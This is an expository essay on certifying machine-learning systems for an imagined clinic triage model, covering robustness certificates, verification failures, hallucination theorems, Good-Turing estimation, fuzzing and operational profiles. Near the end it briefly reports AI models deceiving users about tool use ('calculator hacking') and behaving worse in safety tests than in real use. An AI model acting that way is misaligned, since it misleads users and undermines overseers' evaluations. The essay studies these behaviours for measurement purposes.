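Many of the competition's problems concern certified robustness, a guarantee that a model's output stays the same within a stated distance of one given input. If *F*(*x*) is the label that the model gives to input *x*, a certificate with radius *r* guarantees that

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

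The bars stand for a distance, and the certifier has to choose how to measure it. Under the maximum distance, *r* limits how much any single number in the input may change. At one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues proved that no change of up to 0.025 alters the advice, and found a change of at most 0.05 that does.

Training a classifier to be robust in this way tends to lower its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the label is correct and provably stays the same when every colour value moves by up to 2 of its 255 steps. For a similar network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

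For networks too large for exact methods, randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that holds with high probability. The certifier adds random noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes the most common label. Let *p*₁ be a lower confidence bound on that label's share and *p*₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The radius, as an ordinary straight-line distance, is then

*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

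where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. For a small image made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, this allows one number to change by 0.64, or all of them by about 3 steps in 255.

The distance used in a robustness proof measures change in the numbers that represent an input, which may not match change in meaning. Shifting a photograph slightly sideways can move it far outside the certified radius, although a person would see the same picture. In text, "chest pain" and "no chest pain" differ by only three characters, and a model that gave both the same label would count as robust even though it mislabeled at least one of them.

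Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their main objection is that a certificate does not show whether the label is correct or whether someone has already tampered with the input. A tampered input can also receive a certificate, for the wrong label. They imagine a useless classifier that gives every input the same label with a score of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, it would have a certified radius of about 0.34 everywhere. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to guide their search, that the guarantee usually doesn't cover rotations and similar changes, and that users who hear "guaranteed" may drop other precautions.

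Defenders have some good replies. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most *r*, and the altered input has a certificate of at least that radius. The original then lies within the certified radius too, so both inputs get the same label, whether or not anyone noticed the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant in this case, though it may still be wrong. A certifier can check correctness on labelled test images by counting only those that are both correctly classified and certified. With ten equally common classes, the constant classifier would score 10%. The operator can also keep the certificates private to avoid helping attackers, as Cullen and colleagues themselves recommend.

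These replies work only if the attacker respects the limit, which an attacker need not do. A certificate is most convincing where the change has a physical limit, such as a sensor's known maximum error.

### Where a proved system can still fail

A proof shows that a mathematical description of a system satisfies a specification. A system with a valid proof can still fail if the specification is wrong, if its environment differs from the one the proof assumes, or if a component the proof doesn't cover malfunctions. The tool that checked the proof may also have a bug, in which case the proof itself may be invalid.

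The ACAS Xu work contains a mild example of a wrong specification. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that these were later judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. That specification was too strict, but one that is too lax is more dangerous because the proof then succeeds and nobody gets a warning.

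Even when the specification is right, a proof may not hold in the real world if it relies on an inaccurate model of the environment. The ACAS Xu proofs concern the network's scores, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following its advice avoids collisions. In one set of competition problems, tools proved that a controller keeps a small drone stable, but the proofs used a second neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. Another set concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, which are produced by an image generator. Those proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, which may not include conditions such as a wet runway at dusk.

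The best evidence about unverified components comes from ordinary software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. The bugs were all in parts that the proofs assumed were correct: the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the operating system. They found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching.

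Software that AI has proved correct shows the same pattern. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof-checking language, reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a data-compression library, into Lean and proved it correct. The central theorem is that compressing any data at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within the output limit. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified zlib with generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors. The two bugs that turned up were outside the proofs. One let an attacker disable the program, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program needs.

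Proof tools also have bugs. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues admit that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee correct answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested solvers on problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples and exposed bugs in three established tools, including α,β-CROWN. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean takes 13 million lines, but Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, short enough for a screenshot, that stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 appeared to accept.

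Lean's developers have since patched the bug. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, is kept small, and several people have written independent kernels. A certifier can run a proof through more than one kernel, which protects against a mistake in any single kernel but not against a mistake in the specification.

### Floridi's conjecture

The systems with the strongest proofs so far do narrow jobs. Floridi, in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, suggests that this is no accident. Floridi defines the certainty *C* of a system as 1 minus its highest probability of error on any input. Its scope *S* is the Kolmogorov complexity of its inputs plus that of its outputs, meaning the length of the shortest programs that describe them. The conjecture is that for every sufficiently expressive system

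*C* × *S* ≤ *k*

where *k* is a constant that is the same for all systems. If so, a system with a wide enough scope could never be perfectly certain. Nobody has proved or refuted this, and Floridi, if forced to choose, would guess that it is an empirical regularity. The supporting evidence consists of related results, such as the undecidability theorems and the theorem that no learning method is best at every task.

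The formula's scales would need adjusting. Floridi takes *k* to be less than 1, but any description is at least one bit long, so no system covered by the conjecture could reach perfect certainty, however narrow its job. The measure of scope is also odd, because "every string of bytes" is a very short description of an enormous set. The verified zlib would therefore count as narrow although it accepts any file. The more useful lesson may be that proofs can cover a huge number of inputs if the correct answer has a short definition.

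The conjecture also concerns only the worst case. If the clinic's model always missed one oddly phrased message, its certainty *C* would be zero, even if it handled every other message correctly. A trade-off between scope and *C* would therefore not prevent a broad system from having a very low error rate.

### The debate over guaranteed-safe AI

Despite these difficulties, proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want powerful systems to come with proofs. They propose three components: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions will meet the specification if the model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability, for example that the chance of harm under the model is below one in a million.

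As with proof-carrying code, a giant neural network can remain unverified, and nobody needs to understand it, as long as it has to submit a proof with each plan or program. A small checker rejects anything without a valid proof, including some safe plans. AI can now write proofs, as it did for zlib, so the traditional objection that they take too much expert labour is much weaker. Writing a proof also requires writing down its assumptions, so that others can challenge them or monitor whether they still hold.

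Critics mostly doubt that the model of the world behind a proof is accurate. Floridi cites Dickson (2024), who argues that safety guarantees are often achievable only in simplified simulations, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022), who propose several layers of assurance because complete verification is infeasible in changing, unstructured surroundings. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help, since a valid proof based on a false model can still reach a false conclusion. A model that allows for everything a patient might do would be true, but hardly any medical advice could be proved safe under it.

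Proponents can answer that many guarantees require modelling only a small part of the world. Proving that an infusion pump never delivers more than a set dose per hour takes a model of the pump, but not of the patient's body. Critics can answer that somebody still has to decide what dose is safe for this patient, and that harms from a general AI system rarely come down to one measurable quantity. Both points seem partly right, and how far a guarantee can go depends on the task. The zlib proof supports the proponents for tasks that are purely digital and where correctness is easy to define. The drone and the taxiing aircraft support the critics, because in both cases an approximation replaced the part of the world that was hard to model.

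The clinic could have a modest guarantee of this kind today. A short program could send every message containing the words "chest pain" to a nurse before the model sees it, and the clinic could prove that the program always does this. The proof would not cover a patient who writes "my chest hurts", so the clinic would still depend on the model to handle that message.

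## How endless new situations can still be improbable

Patients can describe chest pain in endlessly many ways, so no word list or test set can include them all. How much this matters to the clinic depends on how often patients use the missing descriptions, which can't be known from their number alone.

Suppose messages come in kinds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and kind *i* has probability 1/2^*i*. Half of all messages are then of kind 1, a quarter of kind 2, and the probabilities add up to one. A certifier who has seen the first 20 kinds has infinitely many still to see, but their total probability is only

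1/2²¹ + 1/2²² + 1/2²³ + … = 1/2²⁰

or slightly less than one in a million.

The total can also shrink much more slowly. Let kind *i* have probability 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These probabilities also add up to one, because each equals 1/*i* − 1/(*i* + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. After 20 kinds, the rest still have a total probability of 1/21, or nearly 5%. The certifier would have to see about a million kinds to bring that total down to one in a million. New kinds keep arriving forever in both cases, but they make up a far larger share of situations in the second.

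### The dispute over inevitable hallucination

A language model hallucinates when its answer isn't acceptable for the question. Several papers argue that every language model must do so, using a diagonal argument related to Turing's. Every possible model is a finite program, so they can all be put in a numbered list, and so can all possible inputs. The papers then define the correct answer to input *i* as some text that none of the first *i* models outputs. Model 500, for example, is wrong on every input from the 500th onwards. Every model is on the list, so every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data.

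*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) presents this as a table of models and inputs, constructed so that each model is wrong on the input where its row meets the diagonal. Xu and colleagues had already proved in 2024 that each model makes infinitely many errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from such a result that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

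That conclusion doesn't follow. Model number one trillion could be right about every input before the trillionth, and these might include every question that anyone will ever ask. Also, no program can compute the correct answers used in the proof, because that program would itself be on the list of models, and every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong. Some real questions are like this, such as whether an arbitrary program ever stops, but the theorem doesn't show that a patient's questions are. The theorem also doesn't apply to the clinic's model, which accepts only messages of limited length and so has finitely many possible inputs.

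The proof also holds only if "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates. Such a system would be useless, so the practical choice is how many questions a system should decline in order to be right about the rest.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version. They then prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. The two results are compatible because infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability, as the first series showed.

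The proof uses a deliberately simple learner called Rote Memorizer. It stores every question and answer in its training data, repeats the stored answer when it gets the same question again, and otherwise returns a blank. It can be wrong only about questions it hasn't seen, and with enough data the total probability of those questions falls below any chosen level. This works whatever the correct answers are, even if no program can compute them.

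The result depends on demanding conditions. The training questions must be independent random draws from the same distribution as the questions the system receives in use, and every training answer must be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues say it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable. There must also be enough training data, and knowing in advance how much is enough requires a limit on how often long questions occur.

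Suppose questions use only 26 letters and a space, and 99.5% have at most ten characters. To be 99% sure of a hallucination rate below 1%, the formula in the proof requires about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ examples. Each extra character multiplies this by more than 27. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about language, no method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

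Suzuki and colleagues don't claim that real models need so much data. Real models exploit regularities in language that Rote Memorizer ignores, but the theorem gives no error rate for such models. It also doesn't cover training data that contain falsehoods or differ from what users ask. Suzuki and colleagues explicitly leave aside a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala, which they describe as showing that hallucinations are inevitable when the training data and the real world have different distributions.

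The reply does defeat the argument that infinitely many errors imply frequent errors. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. That seems right, but it helps little if nobody can obtain the data. They also concede that whether a small enough probability counts as negligible depends on the field. They give the example of data compression, where engineers routinely ignore very improbable events.

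### Kinds seen exactly once

Rote Memorizer's error rate is at most the total probability of everything it hasn't seen, which statisticians call the missing mass. The clinic's certifier can't add it up directly, because that would require a list of the unseen kinds and their probabilities, but can estimate it from a sample.

A message in the sample of 10,000 is new compared with the other 9,999 exactly when its kind appears nowhere else in the sample. If *f*₁ kinds appear exactly once among *n* messages, then a share *f*₁/*n* of the messages are new in this sense. Since all the messages came from the same random process, this share is a good estimate of the chance that the next message will be of a new kind.

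The algebra is short. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of kind *i*. That kind appears exactly once if one of the *n* messages is of kind *i* and the other *n* − 1 are not. The single message can be in any of *n* places, so the probability is *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives

average of *f*₁/*n* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is also the average missing mass after *n* − 1 messages, since it adds up, over all kinds *i*, the chance that the next message is of kind *i* and none of the earlier ones was. On average, the estimate is therefore too high for a sample of *n* messages, by at most 1/*n*. The derivation holds for any number of kinds, even infinitely many.

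This is the Good-Turing estimate. Alan Turing developed it with I. J. Good during the Second World War, while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The cipher's operators chose three-letter groups from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next group was to be one that the codebreakers had already seen. Good published the analysis in 1953. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates a simplified version with 17,576 possible groups, some much likelier than others. In 2,000 messages, 802 groups appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1% chance that the next message uses a new group. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

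Now suppose the clinicians sort the 10,000 messages by complaint and find 120 kinds that appear only once. The estimate is 120/10,000, so about 1.2% of future messages will be of kinds that the sample doesn't contain. Among the 990,000 messages that nobody read, that is about 11,900. (Another random sample could easily have 110 or 130 such kinds, so a cautious certifier would allow some margin.)

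The sample also tests the model on such messages, because a random sample includes new kinds of complaint in roughly the proportion in which they occur in use. In this sample, 120 kinds appeared only once. If the model usually failed on unfamiliar complaints, some failures should appear among these 120 messages.

Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, use this connection to answer the claim that performance on cases already seen reveals nothing about unseen ones. They treat each distinct input as its own kind. If a large sample contains hardly any repeats, most later inputs will also be new, so the overall error rate can't differ much from the error rate on unseen cases. For a data set of 4,177 abalone shells with no repeats, they show with 95% confidence that the two rates differ by at most 3.8 percentage points. When repeats are common, the limit is too loose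 to be useful. It is 65 points for a data set of 20,000 printed letters with 1,332 repeats.

They also show that the error rate on unseen kinds is at most *e*/*M*, where *e* is the overall error rate and *M* is the missing mass, because errors on unseen kinds are only some of all errors. If the clinic's test supports a limit of three misses per 10,000 messages overall and *M* is 1.2%, the model misses at most 2.5% of messages of unseen kinds.

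This is weaker than it sounds, because only 2% of messages are urgent. If that share also holds for unseen kinds, a model could miss every urgent message of an unseen kind and still be within the limit. At that rate, only two or three of the 120 one-off messages would have been urgent. The certifier therefore has some evidence about how the model handles new kinds of message, but very little about how it handles new kinds of urgent message, and would need a much larger sample of urgent messages to learn more.

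### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and runs the software on each. If nothing crashes for a week, the tester wants to know the probability that the next input will expose a bug, which is called the residual risk.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the code and whether it crashes. The first crash would therefore be a new species, so the chance of a first crash can't exceed the chance of finding a new species, which the Good-Turing method estimates.

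In Böhme's example, the fuzzer AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in many browsers. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance of a new path was therefore about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen below 1 in a million.

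Estimating how *many* species remain is much harder. At 24 hours, a related formula gave an estimate that AFL had found about 98% of the paths it could ever reach. By the end of the week it had found about 300 more, so the true share at 24 hours was at most about 95%. Hundreds of paths can go unnoticed for a long time if inputs rarely take them.

Böhme argues that testing can show the absence of bugs "with a certain likelihood", in answer to Dijkstra's remark that it never shows their absence. But this likelihood is about whether the next input will reveal a bug, and that chance can be very small even when a bug certainly exists. The statistics also hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate, as Böhme notes, and an attacker may choose others.

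Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the usual estimate is often much too high. Testers commonly count pieces of code, rather than whole paths, as species, and a single run passes through many pieces. In an invented example, four pieces have appeared exactly once after 99 runs, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 4%. The hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the program and adds about a thousand new pieces, which raises the estimate to 1,021/100, or 1,021%, even though a probability cannot exceed 100%.

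They correct this by counting runs instead of pieces. They divide the number of runs that contain at least one piece seen nowhere else by the total number of runs, which gives 3/100 in the example. If every run belonged to exactly one species, both methods would give the same answer.

To test the correction, Lee and Böhme fuzzed eight real programs for 24 hours, 20 times each, with inputs that didn't depend on earlier results. They then ran the fuzzer for another 24 hours to measure how often further inputs reached new code. The corrected estimate's median error was about a fifth of the usual estimate's. The reduction in error ranged from 5% for the image library Libpng to 98% for the database program Sqlite3. In one run on the font library Freetype2, 425 pieces of code had each been reached exactly once after 24 hours, by just 59 inputs. When the fuzzer then generated as many inputs again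 as it had in those 24 hours, 58 of the new inputs reached new code.

The difference matters to a tester who wants to stop once the chance of reaching new code falls below one in a thousand. In the test of Sqlite3, the chance fell to that level after about 6 minutes. A tester using the corrected estimate would have stopped after 7 minutes, and one using the usual estimate after nearly 6 hours.

Even the corrected figure is a very cautious estimate of the risk of *bugs*, because most new code contains none. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find, the corrected figure's average error was 39 to 348 times the true risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the usual method. When inputs are independent and someone checks every result, a simple count of failures supports a much lower limit on the failure rate. At the clinic, 10,000 messages without a miss set a far lower limit than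 a missing mass of 1.2% does. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much of the clinic's traffic is new.

The correction would also matter if the clinicians tagged each message with several features, such as symptoms and medicines. A message in which a patient lists five unusual medicines would add five tags seen only once, but the certifier should count it as one message.

### What the estimate leaves out

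The missing mass depends on how people sort situations into kinds. If the clinicians treat every exact wording as a separate kind, nearly all 10,000 messages will be unique and the missing mass will be close to 100%. If they use only two kinds, "about symptoms" and "about something else", it will be close to zero. Both figures are correct but of little use to the clinic.

Kinds are useful if they group messages that the model handles alike, but clinicians can't easily tell which messages those are. They might put 300 messages about indigestion into one kind because the messages are medically similar, yet the model may be right about 299 and wrong about one with unusual phrasing. A familiar kind can therefore contain failures that the estimate of novelty doesn't reflect.

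Missing mass also measures how often unseen kinds of situation occur, not how much harm they do. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that a million lottery tickets are unlikely to include a jackpot, although the jackpot matters most to the players.

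The method also assumes that future situations come from the same source as the sample. Lee and Böhme studied fuzzers that violate this assumption by changing their inputs in response to earlier results. One existing estimator designed for such fuzzers gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and more than 2,000 on average. A new infection could likewise make the clinic's estimate too low.

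### When rare cases add up

Testing can also reveal failures for the developer to fix. How much a fix helps depends on how the remaining failures are spread across different kinds of situation. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds in which a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In both, the developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem that appears.

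| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average miles between surprises of one given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | Almost certainly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average miles between surprises after the fixes | Too many to matter | 1.01 million |

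With 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes reduce the rate of surprises by only 1%. Halving the rate would take about 69 billion test miles, even if every fix worked at the first attempt. Koopman calls this distribution heavy-tailed. Each case is so rare that testers will probably never meet it, but there are so many cases that together they make up most of the risk.

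The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish the two worlds even though both produce the same number of surprises. It estimates the chance that the next surprise will be new from the share of surprises that are the only ones of their kind. In the first world, hardly any kind will have appeared exactly once, so the next surprise will almost certainly be familiar. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be the only ones of their kind, so the next has about a 99% chance of being new. A developer could apply this check to a log of real incidents before deciding whether to keep fixing them one at a time. In either world, a thousand surprises in a billion miles are enough to measure the rate of surprises, even if the tail is heavy.

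Koopman's figures are illustrative, and the 2018 slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that a heavy tail "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing each failure. In a later essay, Koopman argues more confidently that companies have realised, after spending tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many unusual cases to catch them all. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but some of the examples make it plausible by showing how ordinary things can combine in an enormous number of ways. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding up a stop sign on a pole are both ordinary sights, yet they call for different behaviour.

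Ordinary software seems to show the same pattern. *On Estimating Incorrectness in the Absence of Evidence* (Böhme, 2026) describes the effort of finding bugs as apparently exponential, even though testers can easily spread the work over many machines.

Fixes may also fail in practice. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. A surprise may also confuse many cars in a fleet at once, before anybody has time to fix the first failure. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the examples of a blizzard, a leap second and Halloween costumes.

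Robotaxi companies have responded by having a car call a human when it is unsure. Koopman thinks this can work if the car detects when it needs help, but machine learning is bad at this because it tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The clinic's default of passing any unfamiliar condition to a nurse depends on the same ability. The certifier could test it by taking the 120 messages that were each the only one of its kind, removing those whose kind appears in the model's training data, and counting how many of the rest the model passed to a nurse.

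## Defining an error rate over realistic situations

The clinic wants to know how the model handles unfamiliar messages, but it also needs an error rate for all the messages its patients send. That rate depends on several decisions that have nothing to do with the model.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the next message is *x*, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the model fails on it. For a model that always gives the same message the same label, *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. If its outputs are partly random, *f*(*x*) can be anything in between. The error rate is

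*e* = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all situations. The probabilities *p*(*x*) make up the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs in actual use.

The formula also works for kinds of message, with *f* as the average failure rate within a kind. Suppose a year at the clinic looks like this:

| Kind of message | Messages | *p* | *f* | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
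| Not urgent | 980,000 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Urgent, plainly described | 18,000 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 90 |
| Urgent, vaguely described | 2,000 | 0.2% | 10.5% | 210 |

The error rate is 0.018 × 0.005 + 0.002 × 0.105 = 0.0003, or 300 misses in a million messages. (Such a model would still have about a 5% chance of getting through the certifier's 10,000 random messages without a miss.)

This formula counts every miss equally, whether the patient had a broken finger or a heart attack. To take account of severity, the certifier can multiply each term by *s*(*x*), the average harm that a failure on *x* causes:

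*h* = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) × *s*(*x*)

Suppose missing a plainly described problem does 1 unit of harm on average and missing a vaguely described one does 20, because patients who describe their problem plainly tend to ring up when nobody replies. The harm over the year is then 90 × 1 + 210 × 20 = 4,290 units, 98% of it from the vague messages. Another model that missed 390 plain messages and 10 vague ones would have an error rate a third higher but do only 590 units of harm.

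The second model looks better only if the weights are right, and choosing them means deciding how many delayed fractures are as bad as one missed heart attack. A certifier who does not want to make that judgment can report a separate error rate for each level of severity.

### Decisions behind the number

A developer can change an error rate without changing the model, by changing which situations count. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, its quiz of factual knowledge, and most models' scores fell. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes the drop to the new set of questions and not to any decline in the models. Adding easy cases lowers the error rate. If the clinic passed a million automatic appointment confirmations through its model every year, the rate of misses per message would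 halve, although the same 300 urgent messages would go unnoticed.

The rate also needs a unit of use. If the million messages come from 100,000 patients and no patient is missed twice in a year, the model misses 0.3% of patients a year, and a patient who stays for ten years has about a 3% chance of being missed at least once. The model averages 0.034 misses per hour, or one every 29 hours. A bigger clinic using the same model would have more misses per hour but not more per message.

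Then someone has to decide what to count as one failure. A patient may write three times about the same pain, and the system may label each message "routine". Under the clinic's specification that is three failures, but a clinic that wants to know how many patients came to harm would count one. It might also exclude a miss that a nurse noticed ten minutes later.

The checker's accuracy matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a checker, human or AI, catches every real miss but wrongly reports a miss in 0.1% of the messages that the model handled correctly. If the true rate is 0.03%, the measured rate will be about 0.13%, and most of the reported failures will be the checker's mistakes. A second clinician could reread the reported cases and remove the false alarms, but wouldn't find real misses that a checker overlooked, because nobody rereads the messages it passed.

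### Building an operational profile

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, developed a systematic way to build operational profiles for conventional software. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) proposed that developers allocate their effort to each function according to its use.

Musa's original procedure divides a system's use first by type of customer, then by type of user, system mode (such as normal running or maintenance), the function people need, and finally the operation the software carries out. The developer estimates the shares at each level and multiplies them. For example, if patients send 90% of the clinic's messages, 30% of patients' messages arrive at night, and 20% of those night-time messages report a symptom, then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 5.4%, of all messages are night-time symptom reports from patients.

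*More reliable software faster and cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when it is complete. Musa (1999) gives the example of Fone Follower, a service that forwards telephone calls. For a subscriber without a pager, an answered voice call has a probability of 0.18 and an unanswered one has a probability of 0.17. A fax call has a probability of 0.15.

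This works well for software that treats one fax call much like another. But the clinic's model has only one operation in this sense, "sort a message", with a probability of 1, and everything that decides whether it fails varies within that operation. University of Washington's *Operational profiles* defines the profile more strictly, as a probability density over the entire input space. That definition would capture the variation, and evaluators of language models can approximate the density by sampling from records of what people have typed.

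In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took a uniform random sample of users' messages from real ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The share of replies showing each kind was their forecast of its rate after release. OpenAI announced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* and still listed it that December in *How we measure alignment*.

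Williams and colleagues could compare the forecasts with what happened for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Where the rate of a fault had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous model, the simulation was more accurate than the naive forecast of "no change" in 8 of 11 cases. Over all 20 faults it was more accurate in only 11, and they report no support for their hypothesis that it would do better overall. Its worst error was on a fault they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2.

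The operational profile was not the main cause of the largest errors. With the same model and simulation, using old conversations instead of new ones caused an error of a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the remaining error came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model.

These results are encouraging for the use of logs, but the same AI grader scored both the simulated and the real replies. A forecast could therefore match the measured outcome perfectly while both were wrong in the same way.

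Logs also leave people out. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. A log also contains only what people asked the old system. If the clinic starts accepting photographs, last year's messages won't include the rashes that patients would rather photograph than describe.

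Outside auditors usually can't get private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication in return for free access. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were surprisingly good given that the conversations were at least two years old, though they came from users of the same company's product.

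A new product may have no log, in which case the developer has to ask experts how common each kind of message is. Their estimates can be rough. If each estimated share is within a factor of two of the true share, the estimated error rate is also within a factor of two of the true rate, because every term in the sum is. But experts give a probability of zero to a kind of message that none of them has thought of, and the estimated error rate could then be wrong by any factor.

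Simulation can supply situations that are impractical to record or dangerous to replay. An AI agent that edits files and sends requests to other computers may do damage if tested on live systems. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. They then used a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It initially picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and past tool responses. The result shows that a simulated session looks real to that judge, but not that rare events, such as a server failing halfway through a task, occur in the right proportion.

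Realism matters because models may behave differently in artificial tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

Stratified sampling starts from a known profile and deliberately distorts it. The certifier divides messages into groups, samples some groups more heavily than others, and then weights each group's failure rate by its true share *W*:

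*e* = *W*₁*e*₁ + *W*₂*e*₂ + …

Suppose 40,000 of the clinic's messages contain an alarming word such as "chest" or "bleeding", and 16,000 of these are urgent. Of the other 960,000, only 4,000 are urgent. A certifier who reads 5,000 messages from each group will see about 2,000 urgent messages, ten times as many as in a plain random sample of 10,000.

However, only about 21 of them will come from the group without alarming words, compared with about 40 in the plain sample. Each miss in that group stands for 192 messages, so one miss more or less changes the result a lot. If the model mostly fails on vague messages, the certifier has learned more about the messages the model handles well and less about those it doesn't. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for estimating very rare failures, but it helps only if someone can guess where those failures are likely to be.

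### Three hundred misses and several percentages

The clinic's 300 misses are 0.03% of all messages and 1.5% of urgent ones. The developer will probably prefer the first figure, but the second is more relevant to a patient with an urgent problem. A model that marked every message as routine would miss every urgent one and still be 98% accurate, because only 2% of messages are urgent.

A nurse who checks the messages that the model marked as not urgent needs to know what share of them are urgent. If the model wrongly marks 49,000 routine messages as urgent, 931,300 messages are left marked as not urgent, and about 0.032% of those are urgent. The nurse would have to read about 3,100 messages, on average, to find one.

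Published figures about language models are just as easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on AA-Omniscience in November. This doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis calculates the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

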